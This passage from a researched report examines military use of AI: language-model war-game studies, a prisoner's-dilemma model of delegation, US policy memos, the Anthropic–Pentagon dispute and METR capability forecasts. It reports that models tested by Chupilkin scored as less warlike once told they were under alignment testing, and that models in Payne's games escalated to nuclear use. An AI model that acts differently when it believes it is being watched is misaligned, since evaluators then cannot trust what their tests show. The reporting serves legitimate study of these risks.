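The results are encouraging for people who can look at the evidence themselves, but much less informative about an officer who depends on the software for what she sees. The cadets also faced no danger or fatigue, and they took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, which is too short to produce the complacency that might develop over months with a reliable system. The comparison also doesn't prove that military training made the difference, because the cadets were already better at the task during practice (77% correct against the civilians' 52%) and took the survey three years later.

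### Language models in war games

An officer can check a label against a picture, but a language model's recommended course of action is harder to check because there may be no correct answer to compare it with. Researchers have tried to learn what such advice would be like by having models play national leaders in simulated crises.

The best-known early study is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024). Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented countries while another model described the consequences. All five escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. It also reports that Xu and colleagues obtained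 similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) added a human comparison by having experts and models play a two-move game about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among players or just state the team's actions. The models in both studies are now several generations old, so the studies matter mainly as the origin of the concern.

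In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 games as leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and there was a small chance that an accident would replace the chosen action with a more extreme one.

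At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one, and the accident rule caused the other two after GPT-5.2 had picked extreme but lesser actions. Payne calls the scenarios "deliberately artificial" and notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

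A later and much larger test had less alarming results, though it was not an exact replication. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions to eight models, again including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, although they threatened to use them in 8% to 22% of answers.

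Payne's rate is higher partly because a game gives models many chances to use a nuclear weapon, rather than the single chance a question gives. His games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 choices between the two players. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, a little under half of the games would include it. That is still far below Payne's 95%, so the rest of the gap must come from the models tested or from the design of the game, including its opponents, deadlines and rules for winning.

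Other experiments confirm how much a test's design affects the results. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and the rules make launching them the best move every time. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch, but all nine took part once the question became a move in an academic game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 20.7. It fell to 7.3 when he added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, and every model's score dropped. Models may therefore look more violent in war games, and more peaceful in safety tests, than they would be in use.

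The games' results may carry over to a real command to some extent, because a staff officer might use one of these models and a real crisis has deadlines too. But a headquarters would have lawyers, allies, rival advisers and a person who makes the choice, and its version of the model would have different instructions and documents. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their study also has no human baseline, so it can't show whether officials would have made fewer nuclear threats than the models. The games are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would recommend escalation in practice.

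These results are better evidence that the models' recommendations are unstable. Jensen's team put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis questions. For 24% of them, a model chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and neither in others. An officer who asks once sees one fluent answer and no sign that another run might have contradicted it. Even if no model is inclined to start a war, she can't judge how much weight the advice deserves.

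### Are people better without it?

Defenders of military AI can reply that people make terrible mistakes without its help. In 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. During the 2026 campaign, a US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Kane and Chaudhry write that the evidence so far points to broader failures in the targeting system, including outdated intelligence and disconnected databases, rather than a discrete AI error.

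These cases show that software should be compared with real staff, not perfect ones, but they don't show that it does better. In the only public comparison for Maven, analysts did better than the software, although they were still wrong about one time in six. Software can also repeat an error on a scale that people rarely match. For example, a program that mistakes a type of water tank for a missile launcher may do so wherever that type of tank appears. Human approval is a poor safeguard when the person approving has the same outdated records as everyone else. If staff followed US doctrine before the school strike, a commander approved it.

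A second reply is that AI can make strikes more precise. It could plausibly have helped in a case like the school, by checking each target against a current list of protected sites or warning that the latest image was years old. Faster staff work could also leave more time for review. But commanders can use that time to attack more targets instead, and the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour suggests that they favor doing so. Precision can also mean only that a weapon lands where somebody aimed it, which doesn't protect people in a building that the staff have misidentified. The benefit is possible, but the public evidence does not yet establish it.

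The case for training and better design has the most support. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the civilians did. They also switched more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of rounds) than when told it was still in training (4.6%). Relying on such information helps only if somebody has tested the system and reports the results honestly. On design, Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that the most effective measures make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

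The aircraft experiments include one such measure, since every participant had to commit to an answer before seeing the advice. With Maven, analysts usually see the software's label first. An army could hide the label from some analysts until they had made their own judgment, or run a language model five times and display the disagreements. Either change would make approval more of a real decision, though it would not supply a missing source of information. Independent judgment also takes time, so the army would need more staff. It would need few at the pace of the Iran campaign, but at 1,000 decisions an hour, an army that adopted the software to reduce staff would need many of those people back.

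## What pushes armed forces to hand over more, and what holds them back?

Careful human review takes staff and time. The strongest argument for skipping it is the fear that a rival will skip it first. Most of the obstacles to handing more over to AI are practical, such as poor data, slow purchasing and too few factories, and far fewer are legal.

### The race as a game

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to keep a person in every decision to fire or delegate those decisions to faster machines. If neither delegates, each scores zero. A state that is faster than its rival gains 3 points, and the slower one loses 3. Each state that delegates also creates a risk of accidental war, which lowers both states' scores by 1 point. These numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

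If only State A delegates, it scores 3 − 1 = 2, and State B scores −3 − 1 = −4. If both delegate, neither is faster and each bears the risk from both sets of machines, so each scores −1 − 1 = −2.

| | B holds back | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B 2 |
| A delegates | A 2, B −4 | A −2, B −2 |

State A does better by delegating, whatever B does. It scores 2 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −4 if B delegates. B reasons the same way, so both delegate and score −2, when both would have scored 0 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither government is reckless or mistaken about the machines.

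The result holds only if speed is worth more than the risk. If being faster were worth only half a point, a state that delegated alone would score −0.5. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and no treaty would be needed. Speed is plausibly worth a great deal to a ship with seconds to stop a salvo of missiles. It is worth less in a long bombing campaign such as the one against Iran, where something other than processing speed seems to have limited the number of strikes.

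The argument also assumes that neither state can verify the other's restraint. If B could catch A cheating and respond within a year, A would score 2 for that year and −2 every year after, so each might keep a promise to hold back as long as the other did. But this restraint may be harder to verify than a limit on missile silos, which satellites can count, because whether a drone waits for a person's approval can depend on software that its owner can change overnight.

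### Flash wars

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, writes that such a race could end in a "battlefield singularity". He takes the term from Chinese military writing and uses it for the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow. An army that kept people in its decisions would then lose to one that did not.

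In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he also warned of a "flash war", a name that alludes to the flash crash of 6 May 2010. Automated trading helped to send US share prices down by about 9% that day before most of them recovered, within about half an hour. Suppose two navies send unmanned boats to patrol the same strait, each with orders to return fire at once. One boat's software mistakes a sudden turn for an attack, and the boat shoots. The other side's boats fire back, nearby missile batteries respond as if a war has started, and ships are sinking before either admiral has read a report. Neither navy could have tested for this, because each keeps its software secret from the other. Nobody has the authority to stop both sides, the way a stock exchange can halt trading when prices fall too fast.

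If the risk of flash war makes two automated forces much more dangerous together than separately, the score when both delegate might be −5 instead of −2. A state whose rival has already delegated would then do better to hold back, which scores −4. But each state would still prefer to be the only one to delegate, so each has a reason to commit first and hope the other gives way. This risk therefore weakens the claim that a race is inevitable, but adds a danger that both sides commit before either backs down.

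Scharre expects the shift towards machine-speed warfare to take decades. But a flash war might come sooner, since it requires only two automated systems that are within range of each other and permitted to fire.

### "Speed wins"

American policy now rests openly on the race argument. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon calls itself, adopted an AI strategy in a memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed on 9 January. Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force, and wrote that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The prisoner's dilemma depends on speed being worth more than the risk, but he gave no estimate of either. He also did not define "alignment", and may have meant agreement among Pentagon offices rather than the behaviour of AI systems.

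The memorandum set up seven lead projects. In Swarm Forge, elite units try out new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Ender's Foundry improves simulations, Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons in hours, and Project Grant concerns deterrence. GenAI.mil and Enterprise Agents are mostly for office work. Hegseth also wanted new AI models in use within 30 days of their public release.

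Some of Hegseth's orders create pressure to use AI even without a rival. Officials must rank AI projects by speed and impact, and the department will base later funding mainly on how much people use a system and what it does for their missions. Exercises that don't use AI meaningfully face a budget review. An officer who finds a tool unreliable may therefore keep using it to protect her unit's funding. A new "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

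The Pentagon's targeting manual, revised in April, goes further towards delegation. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on systems in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible, because the chapter concerns the future and the official was describing current practice.

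### The June memorandum and the policy on autonomous weapons

President Trump's own orders put more weight on control. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, requires national security agencies to adopt AI faster but also to make sure it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its results and to "take corrective action as needed". On the three tests of control, this means people must be able to overrule a system or withdraw it, but a person need not make each decision.

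The memorandum also makes commanders accountable for ensuring that AI is used consistently with civil liberties and without censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, but it does not specify who is accountable for a mistaken strike. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially alter an AI system that troops depend on without the government's approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in mid-battle, but it also removes a way for someone outside the chain of command to shut the system off.

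Trump's national security AI memo requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. Nguyen and Horowitz assess this rule in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Their institution, the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the rule as aimed at firms that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The memo doesn't mention such limits, but an agency could easily read the rule as covering them.

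Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The directive has never banned these weapons, but it sets conditions for building them. The 2023 version requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean that a person approves each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the military must also test the hardware and software, train operators to understand a weapon's limits, and give them controls they can readily understand. The summary in AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* adds that people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. When the Pentagon issued the 2023 version, Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for it, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular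 weapon system", as Breaking Defense reported.

The new version was still pending on 24 July, according to Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 September, and no replacement was widely reported. The Pentagon may have issued one without announcing it, as it did when it revised its targeting manual.

Organisational change has been easier to see. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) obtained a planning memo of 30 November, reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that requires a first operating capability by 1 October 2027 and a nominee for commander by 7 January. The command was still only a plan in early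 December. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. The command's approved mission is mainly to build cheap unmanned equipment in large numbers. That would produce more machines able to carry autonomous software, but human-piloted drones would serve the mission just as well.

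### Who checks the machines?

Both sets of orders rely on someone testing whether the systems work. Trump's memorandum calls for common testing methods within 120 days and a test range for AI. But in May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing cut from 94 people to around 45.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of 10 military AI projects, including tools that identify targets and process surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises what an official from each project told the auditors. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's guidelines for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone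 would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that helps teach staff those guidelines had filled three of its 10 authorised posts by February, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest.

Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, when a team may reasonably not have a monitoring plan yet. Identifying a risk is also what a careful team should do. The staffing figure is harder to excuse, because three people can't teach or advise a department with millions of personnel. Requiring systems to be controllable has little effect if nobody has time to check whether they are.

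### Anthropic against the Pentagon

A supplier could also act as a check by refusing to let the military use its model in certain ways. Anthropic tried this after signing a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company sought assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on access for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed.

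Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough to be safe in autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The Pentagon feared that a model with built-in restrictions might stop working during an operation and get people killed. There is also a constitutional argument for the Pentagon's position, which is that military officers, unlike a software company, answer to an elected president. But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the Pentagon's own policy does not forbid any particular autonomous weapon. So the disagreement was real, even if the Pentagon had no immediate plan to build the weapons Anthropic had in mind.

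On 3 March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged both designations. A US appeals court upheld one. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down the other, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban on the company and an order that barred military contractors from doing any business with it, as The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports.

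On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why the two rulings differed. Lin had read the statute in her case as requiring a bad motive. The appeals judges did not dispute that Anthropic had none, but they held that the second statute requires only a reasonable judgment that a product is risky. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company that openly enforces limits on its product does not pose the kind of risk the statute covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation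 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own contracts and its contractors' work on them, while the wider ban remains blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

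Competition also pushes AI suppliers to accept fewer limits on military use. Steckler notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guardrails Anthropic had demanded. A company that insists on limits can lose work to one that doesn't, and Anthropic says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars. Hegseth's January memorandum also ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into every new contract for AI services. Both rival firms faced criticism and resignations over their contracts, so employees can still hurt a company that signs such a deal, although they did not prevent these contracts.

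### Eight barriers

Armed forces may be slow to adopt AI even when ordered to move fast. The US Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test, and Steckler uses this example to introduce eight barriers to the military's use of AI: technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucratic processes, political obstacles, industrial challenges, testing requirements, systems integration, and oversight. His main example of the technology is the autonomous drone.

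One technical problem is a lack of suitable data. Waymo, a maker of driverless cars, trains on more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars will operate, and it still uses remote staff to help the cars out of difficult situations. An army has no comparable data for a battlefield it has not yet seen. Hegseth's memorandum lists two decades of operational data among America's advantages, but in 2024 the manager of an Army AI programme described the service's data as unlabelled, scattered and in "pretty tough shape".

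Military culture makes armed forces slow to adopt new methods and slow to drop them. From 2014 the Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones. Units began leaving the ageing Shadows at home when they went to war, yet the Army kept the arrangement until 2025. Steckler's squadron was named the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The same habit would delay the adoption of AI, but it could also keep a bad system in service long after its users had stopped trusting it.

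The Replicator programme faced several barriers. The Biden administration promised in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline the programme had delivered hundreds, most of them a munition that costs about $100,000 and had performed poorly in Ukraine. Officials involved blamed purchasing rules and a selection committee whose members may have lacked technical expertise. American factories also lacked capacity, and the country depends on China for drone batteries and rare earth minerals. One manufacturer said it costs "literally 100 times more" to build drones without Chinese components.

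Replicator is a useful precedent for the deadlines of 2026. Hegseth's seven projects were due to give their first demonstrations by 9 July, six months after his memorandum, but a demonstration to one group of users can succeed years before a system reaches the whole force. In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was still describing the network of battle-management agents as something "we are building". Some programmes move faster. SpektreWorks, a small firm, won a $30 million contract in the summer of 2025 for an attack drone copied from an Iranian design, and US forces were flying it in combat less than a year later.

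Steckler acknowledges that software is easier to build and spread than drones, and Maven's rapid growth in 2026 supports this. The barriers he describes are therefore a better reason to doubt that robot armies will arrive soon than to doubt that military staffs will come to rely on AI for planning and targeting.

### Why war is a hard place for AI

The political scientist Jon Lindsay describes an obstacle that more money and better management would not remove. In his article "War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus", he argues that commercial AI succeeds because it works inside stable institutions. An online shop that predicts what customers will buy has settled law, common ways of recording a sale, and millions of past purchases that resemble the next one. The shop can also check its predictions, because the customer either buys or doesn't. War takes place where shared institutions have broken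 down. Enemies hide, lie and change their methods as soon as they stop working, so past data can mislead. Commanders may also disagree about what counts as success.

AI should therefore do best in the parts of a military that resemble a business, such as maintenance, supply and personnel, and worst in deciding whom to fight and how. Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb have also argued that human judgment becomes more valuable as machines make prediction easier, because people must still decide what to predict and what to do about it.

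The war in Ukraine partly supports this view, since decoys fool the sensors there and pilots still choose targets. But in a long war of attrition, thousands of drone flights a day against the same types of vehicle give machines the kind of repeated, recorded task they learn well from. Lindsay's argument is therefore stronger for strategy, and for the first weeks of a new war, than for the last few hundred metres of a drone's flight.

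Lindsay explains why AI would perform badly, but this doesn't show that governments would refuse to use it. A frightened government might delegate to a system that works poorly if it believed the alternative was defeat.

### What a total war would change

Steckler finds that a total war with an equal opponent would reduce most of his eight barriers. Congress would find the money, officers would give up familiar equipment, and officials would shorten their reviews. Factories and supply chains would take longer, some technical problems would remain, and making thousands of systems work together would still be hard. He adds that a war might not leave time to build the factories and rewrite the doctrine.

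For anyone worried about control, this finding matters more than the slow pace in peacetime. Most of the barriers make delegation hard to do well, and delay harmful delegation only as a side effect. They would weaken when the temptation to delegate was greatest. Testing and oversight exist partly to stop unsafe systems, but streamlined reviews would weaken them too. Steckler wants to modernise testing and oversight now instead of removing them, arguing that gutting them could endanger soldiers and make troops less willing to use the equipment.

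Lindsay's argument holds up better in this test, because a total war would not make the enemy less deceptive or the data more stable. An army could then delegate more to AI and perform worse, which is closer to the accident in the flash-war scenario than to an AI seizing command.

### International limits

States have come closest to agreement on nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden, then US president, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use them. The race game may explain why. For a country whose submarines can retaliate after any attack, the risk of a catastrophic mistake far outweighs the small gain from deciding in seconds. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has more reason to decide quickly.

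The statement isn't backed by inspections and covers only the decision itself. AI could still help to detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a reply, and a leader with a few minutes to act would then have the same difficulty as the officer whose only information comes from the software. American rules have also become less clear. A framework accompanying Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security barred agencies from removing humans from steps critical to a president's nuclear decision. Trump's June memorandum rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", which apparently includes that framework. But the 2022 review of US nuclear policy contains the same principle, so the change doesn't show that the US has abandoned it.

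The two powers have no comparable agreement on other kinds of autonomous weapons. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, calls them "politically unacceptable" and in 2023 urged states to conclude a binding treaty by 2026. Government experts have discussed them in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Their latest mandate was to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so a single military power can block a text. The mandate also left open whether the agreement would be binding, and compliance with a treaty would still be hard to verify.

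Rules about visible behaviour are easier to check. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should act near each other, and either navy could see when the other broke the rules. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in 2021. It might set minimum distances between unmanned patrols, for example, or define signals that warn others away. Neither side would have to reveal its software or give up its speed. Such an agreement would reduce the danger if both sides delegate, but it would not stop the race.

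## How fast are AI abilities growing, and how fast do they spread?

The speed of any race to hand decisions to machines is limited by how fast the machines improve and how fast organisations adopt them. Fears of AI taking control combine three trends: what AI can do in tests, how widely people use it, and how much it decides without them. Suppose a model can plan a brigade's supplies in an exercise. If fifty brigades start using it, its use has spread, but officers may still read every plan. The brigades have handed over a decision only when their lorries leave on a plan that nobody has read. These trends can move at very different speeds, so test scores can rise quickly while people keep making the decisions.

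### Measuring ability in hours

The best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the method on a page it keeps up to date, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

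METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time, a step that Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* also describes. One way to write the curve is:

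p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. For a task as long as the horizon, t / h is 1 and p is one half. The horizon measures a task's difficulty by the time a person needs, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster.

A model that succeeds half the time is far from reliable. METR first estimated the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 2 hours 17 minutes. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on LessWrong, noted that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. These two figures imply that b is about 0.8, and on that curve GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. The 99% figure is an illustrative extrapolation, not a measurement. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because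 measuring them accurately would require many more very short tasks.

Retrying helps with only some of the tasks an AI fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How much this unreliability matters depends on the consequences of failure. An attacker who probes a thousand networks can fail at half of them and still get into 500. A supply system that must complete ten tasks in a row, each with an independent 50% chance of success, would complete all ten about once in a thousand attempts.

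METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite it adopted in January 2026 has 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. The best models also complete most of the suite, which leaves few failures for estimating the task length at which their success rate falls to 50%. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimated horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added its warning in May, along with a result for the newer Claude Mythos Preview.

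### From 16 hours to a month of work

When METR (2026) enlarged the suite, it also recalculated how fast horizons were growing and found that they had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates allow a rough estimate of when a model could complete a month-long task with a 50% success rate.

The dates below assume that the best model had a horizon of 16 hours in May 2026. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so reaching a one-month horizon takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂ 10.4).

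| Doubling time | Time to reach 167 hours | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 131 days | 14½ months | July 2027 |
| 196 days | 22 months | March 2028 |

The calculation assumes that growth continues at a steady rate and that success half the time is enough. It also assumes that the month-long task resembles METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a month here means a month of a newcomer's work. Someone who knows the project might need far less time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential growth but very different horizons.

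An error in the starting point would matter less than an error in the rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the true starting point were 7 hours instead of 16, AI would reach month-long tasks between three and a half and eight months later.

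There is reason to doubt the fastest rate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as they lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed this easier range during 2024, which makes growth since then look faster than it was. But growth remained quick afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled about every 113 days, though this estimate rests on only two models.

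Another check uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports Epoch's estimate that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. These figures imply that the horizon doubles every 111 to 130 days.

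A 50% horizon of one month during 2027 is therefore a reasonable projection for tasks like METR's. Reliable success on month-long tasks would take longer. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, which is 5.4 doublings short of a month. At METR's rates, those doublings would take between 16 and 35 months.

### Tests are tidier than work

METR's newest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, says some abilities are still growing exponentially but models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found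 none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The likely reason is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and developers reward it for succeeding. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but less well for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for a year whether the choice was good. War has the same difficulty, since a commander can't replay a campaign to find out whether another plan would have worked.

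OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, a report of November 2026, covers work inside the company, where tasks are less tidy than in tests. It estimates that in October agents working alone completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These are the company's own estimates, and it warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. Even so, the October rate on tasks of two to four hours is only about what METR's tests would predict for GPT-5, a model then more than a year old, which suggests that success at real work lags well behind success in tests.

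Naam thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the forecasts. He calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The task lengths projected from test scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. He adds that this task length grew much more slowly at OpenAI from June to October than the projections implied.

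His evidence is stronger on reliability than on the overall rate of progress. By October, OpenAI's agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at that modest success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had picked easier tasks. Agents can improve quickly at long tasks while still failing at a persistent share of short ones. The rapid growth supports the fear that AI will soon be able to attempt much bigger projects, but the failures support sceptics who doubt that anyone could safely leave it to run them.

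### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

All these projections assume a fixed doubling time. That time could shrink if AI helped researchers build better AI, which then helped them more, a process called recursive self-improvement. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic and published their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

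The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI but considered that share very uncertain. METR was more confident that faster growth in the computing used for training was not the cause.

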